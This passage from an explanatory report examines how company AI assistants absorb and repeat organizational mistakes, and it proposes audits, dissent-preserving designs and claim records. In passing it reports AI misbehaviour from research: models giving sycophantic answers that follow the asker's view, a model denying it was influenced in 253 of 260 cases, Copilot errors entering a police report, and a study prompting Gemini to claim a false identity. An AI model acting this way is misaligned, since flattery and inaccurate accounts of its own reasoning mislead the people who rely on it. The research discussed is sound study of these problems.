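Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes, had influenced the force's assessment, and the committee agreed. Both accepted that the match carried a real risk of disorder, and neither found evidence that antisemitism had motivated the recommendation. But the errors about Amsterdam exaggerated the disorder there and the part Maccabi's fans had played in it. The force's report claimed that the fans had thrown members of the public into a river. According to the Dutch police, the person who ended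 up in the water was a Maccabi supporter, apparently put in a canal by a pro-Palestinian group.

Not every error in the report came from AI. The report also claimed that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers, a figure the chief constable later called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told Cooke that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris.

The force also missed chances to hear other views. It consulted local Jewish representatives only after recommending the ban. It asked the Dutch police about Maccabi's fans, but apparently did not ask police in places where the club had played more recently. Some material in the report never went through the force's own intelligence checks.

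In the police case, Copilot supplied the errors, and people who already expected trouble from the fans failed to check them. At the software firm, the mistake starts with the staff and the assistant absorbs it. Neither inquiry suggests that Copilot took the false claims from police files, or reports that it later found the police documents and cited them, so the case covers only the step where an AI's answer becomes an official claim. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced an investigation into the conduct of the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member.

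### What can break the cycle

The police account was publicly challenged in November 2025, when *The Sunday Times* checked it with the Dutch police, who had been in Amsterdam and didn't rely on anything the West Midlands force had written. The software firm's former customers could provide a similar independent check if someone asked them.

New evidence may not be enough if the feedback from the assistant's answers is strong, so the firm also has to weaken that feedback. In the mathematical model of lock-in, everyone takes a fresh measurement in every round, but the group still ends up wrong when the feedback is above a threshold. If 100 employees each give the assistant half as much weight as their own judgment, the threshold is 100 × λ₁ × 0.5 = 1, where λ₁ is the weight the assistant gives each employee. That weight must therefore be below 0.02. Keeping the assistant's answers out of the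 search index would help, though employees who rewrite an answer in their own words would bring it back in. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* also mentions fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data as forces against lock-in, but doesn't measure their strength.

An accurate assistant can improve people's own judgment. In the dots experiment, people who worked with the accurate algorithm cut the average error of their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. So if the firm established that setup was the problem and corrected its documents, the assistant could help spread the right explanation too.

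Varied users can also help if they have their own evidence and act on it. People may have recovered in Music Lab because they could still judge each song for themselves. New recruits help in a similar way in March's model of organizational learning. At the software firm, a marketer, a salesperson and a new hire who have all read the sales guide add little variety. One support agent who has watched customers struggle with setup adds more, if the agent's account gets into the files.

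The discount pilot could also produce outside evidence. If customers with the 15% discount leave as often as those without it, price probably isn't the main reason they leave. But if the manager asks the assistant why the pilot failed, it will search the same documents and may suggest a bigger discount.

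## How to test an assistant for absorbed mistakes

If the software firm asks its assistant why customers leave, the assistant will cite price, but the firm won't know whether that answer comes from the files, the fine-tuning, the person asking or the model's general knowledge. Each source needs a different fix, and an audit could distinguish them. The procedure below combines methods that researchers have published separately, and no known study has run the full procedure on a real company's assistant.

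### Collecting the claims

The firm first needs claims from its own documents that somebody has checked against outside evidence, such as product logs or calls to former customers. Mistakes the firm has already discovered are convenient to use. If it has corrected them in writing, the test should use a copy of the archive from before the correction.

Half of the claims should be true. *GeoContext* (2026), a test of how well models judge claims about location, points out that a model that answers no to everything gets a perfect score on false items. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to check the assumptions behind questions about cancer. It correctly rejected 93% of the false assumptions but accepted only 33% of the true ones. Web search hardly helped on those questions. People may react similarly.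 Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) report in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* that common ways of fighting misinformation can also make people doubt accurate information.

The true and false claims should cover similar topics and appear in about the same number of documents. Otherwise an assistant could score well just by trusting whichever claims appear most often.

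A test set split evenly between questions with and without false assumptions is good for diagnosis but doesn't reflect ordinary use. Wang and colleagues labeled 100 real chatbot questions by hand and found a false assumption in about 13. When they weighted their results by that share, asking the model the question directly beat every method designed to catch false assumptions. A firm choosing between fixes should weight its results in a similar way, using the share of false assumptions in questions its own staff have asked.

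### Comparing four versions

The firm then puts the same questions to four versions of the assistant: the general model and a fine-tuned model, each with and without retrieval. All four should have the same system prompt and no memory of past chats. The firm should drop any instruction to answer only from supplied documents, because the two versions without retrieval won't have documents.

Here are invented results for 40 false and 40 true claims. An answer endorses a claim if it presents the claim as true or probably true, rather than only reporting that a document makes the claim.

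| Version | False claims endorsed | True claims endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| General model alone | 4 (10%) | 14 (35%) |
| General model with retrieval | 18 (45%) | 34 (85%) |
| Fine-tuned, no retrieval | 16 (40%) | 30 (75%) |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 26 (65%) | 36 (90%) |

The general model can't have learned its four mistakes from the firm's files, so these mistakes are probably popular beliefs that the firm shares. Retrieval adds 35 percentage points, which suggests that the documents in the prompt cause many of the mistakes. Fine-tuning adds 30 points even with no documents in the prompt, so cleaning up the search index would probably leave many mistakes in place.

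Retrieval and fine-tuning together produce an endorsement rate of 65%, close to the 63% expected if they worked independently. The general model leaves 90% of the false claims unendorsed. Retrieval alone lowers that to 55% and fine-tuning alone to 60%, so together they should leave 0.9 × 55/90 × 60/90, or about 37%, unendorsed.

But 40 claims are too few to be confident about this. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is:

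Margin = 1.96 × √[*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

With *p* at 0.65 and *n* at 40, the margin is about 15 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 50% to 80%. That range includes 75%, the figure the firm would get if the two effects added up. The calculation treats the 40 claims as a random sample of the firm's mistakes, which they won't be if the firm picked the ones it knew about.

Even this margin is slightly too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of different sizes and found that with 100 questions, ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when an assistant endorses none or all of the false claims, because it then gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, gives a range of 0% to 9% for none out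 of 40, and 50% to 78% for 26 out of 40.

To compare two versions, the firm should look at each claim, not just the totals. Both versions were tested on the same claims. If the 45% and 65% had come from different sets of claims, the margin of error on the 20-point difference would be about 21 points, so the difference could be chance. With the same claims, the firm can count how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose adding fine-tuning to retrieval made the assistant endorse 10 claims it had not endorsed before and stop endorsing 2 that it had. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time.

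Answers to five wordings of the same claim will tend to agree, so asking about 40 claims in five ways each provides less evidence than asking about 200 separate claims. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it estimates the uncertainty. It also compares two samples from the same model to show how much of a difference comes from chance alone. Both steps would be easy to add here.

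The column of true claims changes the picture. *GeoContext* separates how well a model tells true from false from how willing it is to say yes. The standard measure of the first is:

Sensitivity = *z*(share of true claims endorsed) − *z*(share of false claims endorsed)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The general model scores −0.39 − (−1.28), and the fine-tuned model with retrieval scores 1.28 − 0.39, both about 0.90. In this example, fine-tuning and retrieval together made the assistant much more likely to agree with the firm but no better at telling when the firm is right. Retrieval alone scores slightly higher, at 1.16, but with so few claims the difference could be due to chance.

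### Separating sycophancy from absorption

An assistant that blames price when customers leave may only be agreeing with the manager who asked. To find out, the firm can ask each question once in neutral words, such as "What are the main reasons customers leave?", once in words that show the asker believes the claim, and once in words that show the asker doubts it. If the assistant blames price even when the question is neutral, sycophancy toward the asker doesn't explain the mistake. The assistant could still be deferring to the employer named in its system prompt. To test for that, the firm would have to vary the named employer separately.

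In *PARROT*, Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) asked 22 models each multiple-choice question twice, once in neutral form and once with a supposed expert confidently endorsing a wrong option. GPT-4, by then an old model, gave the expert's answer 80% of the time. In 54% of all cases it had switched from the right answer, and in 17% from a different wrong one. In the remaining 9%, it must have given the same wrong answer to the neutral question too. A test with only the leading question would count all 80% as sycophancy. If an assistant has absorbed a firm's mistakes, the share of cases where it gives the same wrong answer to both versions could be much larger.

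A stated opinion can also be evidence, so it is reasonable for the assistant to move somewhat towards it. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a third wording, which attributes the opinion to an unspecified other person. Suppose the assistant puts the probability that price is the main reason at 60% when the question is neutral, 68% when it says "someone" thinks so, and 80% when it says "I" think so. The first 8 points may be a response to information, but the other 12 appear only because the opinion is the asker's, so they are a better measure of sycophancy.

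This control matters because, as Kumar and Chopra found, an apparently credible source often sways models more than a user does. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) confirmed this in four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They also found that telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference, which is evidence against the idea that the models were mainly seeking the user's approval.

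An assistant can also score low on sycophancy because it resists suggestions in general, including correct ones. In the same study, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also accepted a credible source's suggestions only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, even though half of those suggestions were correct. Shapira and colleagues found that system prompts meant to reduce sycophancy had a similar side effect.

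Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, provide a way to put both problems on one scale. They wrote 32 prompts about each of 349 claims, had other models judge how much belief each prompt and each response expressed, and fitted a line:

Log-odds in the answer = α + β × log-odds in the question

The slope, β, measures how much the assistant's answer changes with the asker's belief. Botas and colleagues study β and use α only to absorb differences between claims. For this audit, α is at least as useful because it gives the assistant's answer to someone with no leaning either way. Suppose α is 1.39, which corresponds to 80% confidence in price, and β is 0.2. The assistant would express 86% confidence to an asker who is 90% sure of price, and 72% to one who gives it only a 10% chance. This assistant is only mildly sycophantic, but it makes the same mistake whichever way the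 asker leans.

### Tasks and sources

Models are more likely to go along with a doubtful claim when given a task. Botas and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 had a slope of about zero in conversation, but 0.19 when the prompts assigned a task. The other leading models they tested also had higher slopes on tasks, up to 0.70. The researchers kept only tasks where the truth of the claim clearly mattered to the user. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) also finds that routine task requests make models less likely to offer corrections.

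The audit therefore needs some tasks that don't involve a question about the claim, like those that Slocum and colleagues and later Sutradhar and Roger used. The software firm could ask the assistant for next year's retention budget, or for an estimate of how many cancellations a new setup guide would prevent. A sensible budget may include discounts anyway, so the firm should compare the assistant's answer with the general model's answer to the same request.

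For each answer, the firm should also record whether the assistant cites a document. It shouldn't rely on asking the assistant afterwards where the answer came from. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) argues that when a document and the model's memory would produce the same text, nobody can tell from the text alone which one the model used.

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had four open models read a one-sentence document and answer a simple question, then asked whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Removing or replacing the document before this follow-up question never changed the model's report, but copying in the stored internal state from a run with a different document did. So the reports depend on something left over from producing the answer. That may be a trace of which documents were available rather than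 which ones the model used, and Afendulev and colleagues don't claim that the reports are reliable in general.

A more direct check is to remove every document containing the claim from a test copy of the store, then ask again in a new conversation. If the assistant still blames price, it doesn't need those documents to do so.

### How much evidence changes the answer

Two assistants can give the same answer today and react very differently to tomorrow's evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, separate a belief's content, which is what the model predicts now, from its weight, which is how many new observations the prediction is worth. They use coin tosses because the right answer is known exactly. Someone who starts with no idea how biased a coin is and sees *k* heads in *n* tosses should give the next toss this probability of heads:

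P(heads) = (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

One head in 2 tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give an estimate of 50%. After one more head, the first estimate rises to 60% and the second only to 51%.

To measure weight, the researchers gave a model some old evidence and then *m* new tosses. They estimated how strongly the final answer still depended on the old evidence (*a*) and how strongly it depended on the new (*S*):

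Weight = *m* × *a* ÷ *S*

If a model is given 16 new tosses and the old evidence still affects its answer four times as much as the new tosses do, the old evidence has a weight of 64 tosses.

The test covered nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Evidence from 64 tosses should count as 64 tosses, but the models treated it as 20 to 53 when given the full sequence and as 9 to 151 when given only a summary of the counts. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Three of the models did much better, at 58 to 67, when they reasoned first and wrote out the counts.

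A firm's documents are mostly summaries, so an assistant may hold to a claim like "61% of customers cited price" much more or much less firmly than the underlying survey justifies. Li and colleagues tested only evidence placed in the prompt or written directly into a model's internal state. They suggest that the same method would apply to retrieval and fine-tuning, but they did not test either.

At the software firm, the auditor could give each version the same notes from ten former customers, eight of whom never finished setup, and see how far the answer moves. How far it should move is harder to know, but Atwell and colleagues avoid that problem by comparing a model with its own stated probabilities. Suppose the assistant first gives price a 75% chance of being the main reason. It says there would be a 10% chance of getting such notes if that is true and a 60% chance if it isn't. By Bayes'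 rule, its confidence after reading the notes should be:

(0.10 × 0.75) ÷ (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.25) ≈ 33%

If the assistant reads them and answers 70%, it has changed its estimate far less than its own numbers imply. The firm can check this without knowing why customers leave. A small gap between the assistant's answer and the implied one doesn't prove that the answer is accurate, because an assistant can be consistent and still start from a bad estimate.

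The auditor should also offer weak or false evidence against true claims. An assistant that gives up a mistaken belief about price after one anonymous complaint isn't usefully open-minded, because it would drop a correct belief just as easily.

### Who marks the answers

With 80 claims, four versions and several wordings, the firm will probably want a language model to do the marking, but that model may share the firm's mistake. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models an answer key with wrong answers substituted for the right ones and told them to mark by it. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a marker fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what guessing would achieve. It often rejected answers that matched the key because they contradicted what it had learned. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so a newer model may be adequate.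 But the same conflict could arise when the key is right. If the firm's key correctly blames setup for customers leaving, a marker that has learned that software customers usually leave over price could reject correct answers.

Using several models as markers helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*) had models choose the better of two responses. Three strong models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they counted as only about 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small set of trusted examples. At the firm, people who have seen the outside evidence could mark perhaps fifty answers by hand and compare their marks with the models'.

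A model's apparent beliefs can also change with its prompt. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, used a system prompt to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini usually kept saying it was Qwen when questioned, and they argue that the prompt may have changed what the model believed rather than made it lie. Results from testing the model by itself may therefore not hold for the tool employees use, which has its own instructions and search. The firm should test that tool as well, and report the result as what the assistant says under those conditions.

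### Mistakes that nobody suspects

The biggest gap in the audit is that its list of false claims can include only mistakes the firm has already found. The ones it hasn't found are likely to do more harm.

A firm can measure how easily its assistant absorbs mistakes by planting false claims in a separate copy of its document store. It writes 40 plausible false claims that it can easily check, such as that most support tickets arrive on Fridays when the log shows Mondays. It adds a randomly chosen 20 to documents in the copy, then asks the assistant about all 40. If the assistant endorses 12 of the planted claims and 2 of the others, planting probably raised the endorsement rate by about 50 percentage points. The firm could also test whether planting a claim in five documents has more effect than planting it in one. It must keep the copy out of the live search index and delete any model fine-tuned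 on the copy. The test can't show which real mistakes the assistant has absorbed.

Outside reviewers could look for mistakes that everyone at the firm shares. They should draw claims at random from the firm's documents, because employees asked to nominate doubtful claims will leave out whatever everyone takes for granted. If reviewers check 50 random claims and find 6 false, the firm can estimate that 12% of such claims are false, with a plausible range of about 6% to 24%. The reviewers also need their own evidence, because a consultant who spends a week interviewing the firm's executives is likely to repeat the executives' mistakes. No known study has measured how well outside reviewers find these mistakes.

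A firm can use forecasts to test for absorbed mistakes without knowing in advance which beliefs are false. Before the discount pilot, the firm could ask each version for the probability that customers with the discount will cancel less often than similar customers without it. Once the results are in, it scores each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the discount makes no difference, a forecast of 80% scores 0.64 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. One forecast proves little, but if the versions with access to the files do worse over several dozen, something in the files is probably misleading them.

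Checking forecasts is slow, and a forecast can come true for the wrong reason. Customers may stay for a discount even if most of those who left did so because of setup. The firm would learn more if it also offered a setup call to a random half of its new customers and asked the assistant to forecast the result.

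## Assistants designed to preserve dissent

An audit will miss many of a firm's mistakes, so employees also need to hear objections while they are making decisions. One simple idea is to have the assistant play devil's advocate, arguing against whatever the group believes. Studies of human groups suggest that devil's advocacy can help, but usually less than authentic dissent, where the person objecting actually disagrees.

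### Assigned and authentic dissent

According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of research on devil's advocacy found that people who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that groups also did better with a devil's advocate than when they relied on experts without any conflict. These findings are encouraging for AI assistants with no stake in the argument, since an assigned advocate doesn't need one.

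The psychologist Charlan Nemeth is more skeptical. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), Nemeth describes an experiment on how much money an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. Participants, who all favored a low amount, discussed the case by computer in groups of four. The experimenters scripted the messages so that participants saw the same arguments for a high amount whether they faced a sincere dissenter or someone playing devil's advocate. Afterwards, those who had faced the sincere dissenter wrote down thoughts on both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate wrote more thoughts in favor of their own position.

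*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared devil's advocates with authentic dissenters, whom nobody had asked to disagree, and kept the two conditions as similar as possible. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and both kinds of dissenter followed the same script. In one version, everybody knew that the devil's advocate believed the assigned position, yet participants proposed no more solutions, and no better ones, than groups without dissent. Authentic dissenters led participants to propose more solutions and more creative ones.

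Nemeth's explanation is that you can't change the mind of someone who is playing a part. *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, in Behavioral Scientist, repeats the point. An assistant instructed to disagree has a similar problem. It would object to a good plan as readily as to a bad one, so only the content of its objection can be evidence against the plan, not the fact that it objects.

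*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members favored the same option, in others one disagreed, and some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to keep groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favorite, and members' confidence helped explain the difference. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) note that devil's advocacy still reduces this bias. An assistant can't create a real minority. Although these experiments didn't test it, an assistant might lower unjustified confidence by showing, for example, that six documents rest on one survey.

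Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, not correct decisions. Roberto (2012) describes an experiment with Brian Waddell and Sukki Yoon that used a murder mystery with the evidence divided among the group's members, another hidden profile. Groups did much better when one member was assigned to question assumptions and encourage the others to think differently. Real disagreement also helps with hidden profiles. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four options in a hiring case. Groups whose members initially disagreed chose better, even when no member had started with the right option.

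Business Standard's book extract *Creating contrarian teams* calls the support for devil's advocacy "mixed", which seems fair. The murder mystery is probably the closest comparison for the software firm, because the firm's evidence about setup is also spread among several people. An assistant that asks "Has anyone seen customers leave for another reason?" might get the support agent to speak. The agent, unlike the assistant, can then argue the point with conviction and answer questions about it.

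### An AI that argues with the group

In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (March 2025), Lee, Kim and colleagues reported an experiment with an AI devil's advocate in group chats. They put 48 Korean participants into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups had to choose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire, once with the AI and once without it. Background information steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one. The seniors also believed they would decide part of the junior's pay.

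About every eight messages, the AI, which ran on GPT-4o, identified the majority opinion and posted a polite question challenging it. On a seven-point scale, participants' average satisfaction rose from 5.10 to 5.55 for the process and from 5.31 to 5.89 for the decision. Juniors felt slightly safer speaking up, but the change was not statistically significant. The researchers didn't measure whether the decisions were better. One senior found the AI useful at first but "tended to ignore it" as the discussion went on.

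A month earlier, *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had described a system that goes further. A junior member privately sends an objection to the AI, which rewrites it and posts it as its own. If the AI has received no objection, it writes a counterargument itself. The paper presents only a design, with no participants or results.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested both approaches with 96 people in 24 groups, using the same kind of task. Each group worked once without AI and once with one of the two systems. The counterargument groups are probably the same 12 groups as in the 2025 paper, because the juniors' safety scores have the same average and spread in both papers, so this part of the study shouldn't count as a replication.

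The table shows the juniors' average ratings, from 1 to 7, and how much they typed.

| Juniors' experience | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe speaking up | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The relay was supposed to protect juniors, but they felt less safe and more marginalized with it. The interviews suggest that this was because some seniors paid little attention to the objections it relayed. The seniors didn't know that a person might be behind the AI's messages. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one explained. The junior, however, knew that the ignored objection was their own. When the AI posted only its own counterarguments, nobody had reason to take it personally if the seniors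 ignored them.

Neither system seems to have given juniors much influence over the outcome, since about 80% of final decisions matched what the seniors preferred. Juniors sent no more messages with the relay than before, although the paper presents it as increasing their participation. They typed more, but the difference wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

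Timing was also a problem. Juniors had to follow the discussion, write to the AI and wait for its next turn, by which time the group might have moved on. Lee and colleagues suggest letting the sender edit and approve the AI's wording and choose when to post it.

The relay could also expose the dissenter it is meant to protect. The system disguises relayed objections by mixing them with the AI's own, but employees at a real firm would probably learn that the feature exists. At the software firm, an objection that mentions the import screen would seem to come from the support team, however the AI words it. The experimental system also stored private messages in a database, and a firm that did the same would have a record of who had dissented.

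These results are tentative because only 12 juniors used each system, in short chats between strangers with assigned roles. They still favor having the AI ask its own questions and leaving employees' objections in their own words. Lee and colleagues would consider a relay mainly where open disagreement carries a severe risk.

### Summaries that leave people out

The minutes of the software firm's pricing meeting left out what the head of support said about setup. An AI that writes the minutes could leave it out too, and its summary might then be the only record of the meeting that the assistant can find.

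*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how well models summarize public opinion. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. They had 18 models summarize the opinions and found that the summaries consistently underrepresented minority views. To score so many summaries, they used a small model trained on people's ratings. Its scores were far from exact, but they correlated better with human ratings (about 0.48) than those of the best general-purpose model (about 0.20).

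In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarize European Parliament debates to see whose speeches were left out. The summaries tended to omit speeches from the middle of a debate, regardless of what the speaker had said. They were also less faithful to speakers of languages other than English and represented left-of-center parties better than others.

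Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" didn't help, but summarizing each speech separately before combining the summaries did. For each speech, the model filled in a form with the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments, any proposals and two or three quotations, then wrote the overall summary from these forms. This method significantly reduced the bias against speakers in the middle for all five models, but the differences between parties and languages remained.

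The software firm could adapt this for its minutes:

1. The model writes a separate entry for each person who spoke, with their position, their reasons and a short quotation.
2. It writes the summary from these entries and lists any disagreement that the meeting left unresolved.
3. Each speaker checks their own entry before it goes into the shared files.

The last step matters because standard automatic measures can give a high score to a summary that reverses a speaker's position, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. The head of support would notice such a reversal immediately. But neither study used company meetings, and parliamentary speeches are longer and more orderly than remarks in a meeting.

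### A record for each important claim

The designs in the rest of this section are proposals based on experiments that tested parts of them. A firm that adopts one should audit its assistant before and after the change.

One proposal is to keep a record for each claim that important decisions depend on, separate from the documents that repeat it. Here is an invented record for the claim about price:

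| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Price is the main reason customers leave |
| Origin | Survey of 41 former customers, of whom 25 chose price from a list that didn't include setup |
| Date | March 2026 |
| Repeated in | Quarterly review, sales guide, pricing proposal, board presentation, page for new hires |
| Objections | Head of support, May 2026: half the complaints are about setup. No follow-up yet |
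| What could settle it | Calls to former customers; setup and cancellation logs |

When a search returns a passage that contains the claim, the software looks up the record and adds it to the prompt. The prompt therefore includes the objection even if the objection shares no words with the question. The record also gives the survey's size and date, which the sales guide leaves out. It lists the five later documents as repetitions, so the firm doesn't need a blunt instruction to count each source once, which can make models discard good evidence. If models have learned to ignore reports that only pass on other reports, the record would also supply the labels they need to do so.

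A person should fill in these records by asking the people who wrote the documents where they got the claim, because software misses many rewrites. If nobody knows, the record should give the origin as unknown. An answer from the assistant pasted into a proposal belongs under "Repeated in", never "Origin".

Records of objections also need to be kept up to date. If someone investigates an objection and finds it wrong, the record should include that result, or the assistant will keep raising the objection. The record should name objectors only with their permission. Naming them lets colleagues ask them questions and hear the case from someone who believes it, but it can also get them into trouble. Doing all this for every sentence in the archive would be too much work, so the firm could start with the twenty or so claims behind its most expensive plans.

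### Keeping claims and evidence apart

The answer itself can also separate what the firm's documents claim from the evidence about whether it is true. Before answering, the assistant would take these steps:

1. It rewrites the question in neutral terms, so "What discount would stop customers leaving over price?" also becomes "Why do customers leave?"
2. It searches the company's documents for claims and looks up their records.
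3. It searches separately for original observations, such as support tickets, product logs and notes from customer calls, and for relevant outside sources. These have their own reserved space in the prompt, so summaries about price can't crowd them out.
4. It sends the neutral question to a second model that has seen neither the company's files nor the first model's answer.
5. It presents the results in separate parts and begins by stating whether they agree.

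The second model's agreement is worth little, but the model can list other possible explanations and the evidence that would distinguish them. Even a list of five common causes that includes setup could prompt the manager to look at the tickets.

It is important that the second model doesn't see the first answer, because models can conform to answers they are shown. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) tested this by giving 11 models multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after six other participants had answered. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the largest models from five families abandoned an average of 23.5% of the answers they had previously got right. The rate rose to 31.3% when the other participants had been right in earlier rounds.

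The others' past mistakes had an even larger effect. When the others had been wrong in earlier rounds but were right this time, the models gave wrong answers to 47.2% of the questions they had answered correctly alone. Weng and colleagues interpret this as learned distrust. If so, a panel of models discussing a question may respond to one another's past performance and neglect the evidence.

Some obvious remedies were unreliable. When previously reliable participants were wrong, asking the models to double-check cut Llama3-70B's conformity rate from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%. In another test, Qwen2-72B conformed more when one of the six other participants disagreed with the rest than when all six agreed. A firm also can't rely on a model to report that it was influenced. When the researchers questioned Qwen2-72B about 260 answers on which it had followed the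 others or reacted against them, it denied being influenced in 253.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, collecting each model's answer before it sees the others' takes almost no extra effort and keeps the models from influencing one another, although it can't remove errors they share. Answers are even less independent when one model plays a customer, an investor and an employee, because the same weights produce all three. This may still be a good way to think of objections, but agreement among the three roles shouldn't count as three separate opinions.

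### The firm's answer before and after

Before these changes, the product manager asks why customers leave and gets one sentence, "Price is the main reason customers leave," with links to the sales guide, the quarterly review and the board presentation. With the claim record, separate searches and a second model, the answer might be:

> It isn't established why customers leave. Five company documents give price as the main reason, but all of them rely on one survey from March 2026, in which 25 of 41 former customers chose price from a list that had no option for setup problems. Support tickets suggest that setup may matter more. Forty customers who later canceled had reported trouble with it, though I don't know how many customers who stayed had the same trouble. The head of support raised the issue in May, and I found no record of a follow-up. A second model, without access to company files,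 listed failed setup, low use, missing features and price as common reasons for canceling business software, but this is general information and isn't about your customers. Calling ten former customers before you decide on a discount would probably tell you more than searching the files again.

The new answer doesn't present setup as the cause, because the tickets aren't enough to establish that. Customers without problems rarely write to support, and perhaps just as many of the customers who stayed had trouble with the import screen. But the manager now knows that the documents aren't separate evidence, and knows whom to ask about setup.

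It is also much longer, which could be a problem because readers often miss corrections in the middle of long answers, so it states the disagreement first, in plain words. For a quick question, the first paragraph might be enough, with the rest available on request.

### When the assistant should challenge a claim

An assistant that did this for every question would be frustrating to use. Someone who asks how many days of leave they have doesn't need a second model's opinion. Employees would also learn to skip the challenges if they were constant, as the senior in the 2025 experiment did after less than half an hour.

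Challenging a plan takes time, even when it is useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against a plan, with dialectical inquiry, in which they also offer an alternative. Across 25 groups, devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but made planning slower. De Dreu and Weingart write that a little conflict may help a team, but the benefit quickly disappears as conflict intensifies.

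A rough calculation can help decide when a challenge is worth the trouble:

Value of a challenge = P(the claim is wrong) × P(the challenge then changes the decision) × loss avoided

Suppose there is a 35% chance that price isn't the main reason customers leave, and a useless discount would cost $200,000. If a challenge has just a 10% chance of changing a wrong decision, it is worth 0.35 × 0.10 × $200,000, or $7,000, far more than the cost of five people discussing it for fifteen minutes. The real value is somewhat lower, because this estimate leaves out the harm when people abandon a correct decision because of a challenge.

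The firm's confidence is a poor guide to the chance that a claim is wrong. A manager who has counted the survey six times would put that chance at 2%, which reduces the value of the challenge to $400. An assistant that relied on such estimates would be least likely to challenge the claims that most need it. It should instead challenge a claim when an expensive or hard-to-reverse decision depends on it, the firm's documents can't settle it, and there is a specific reason for doubt, such as a single or unknown origin, an unanswered objection, or observations that point the other way.

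Such an assistant could also give weak views too much weight. Lee and colleagues warn in their description of the relay system that amplifying minority opinions without checking them may introduce new biases. Nemeth would reply that dissent makes people think more broadly even when the dissenter is wrong. That justifies letting people hear a weak objection once, but not giving it half the answer. The assistant should give a paragraph to an objection supported by forty tickets, but if one employee suspects without evidence that customers leave because of the logo, it can mention that in a clause or leave it out.

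Lee and colleagues suggest that the AI step in during meetings when a group converges quickly, when members keep agreeing without adding evidence, or just before a final decision. They favor short questions over rebuttals. At the software firm, the assistant could ask, "If price were the main reason, what would we expect to see in the cancellation logs?" Once people have answered, it should drop the matter unless new evidence arrives.

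Because groups can ignore the question, Lee and colleagues also suggest asking them to respond to it before they close the decision. One line in the minutes would be enough, such as "We'll call ten former customers by Friday," with the name of the person who will do it.
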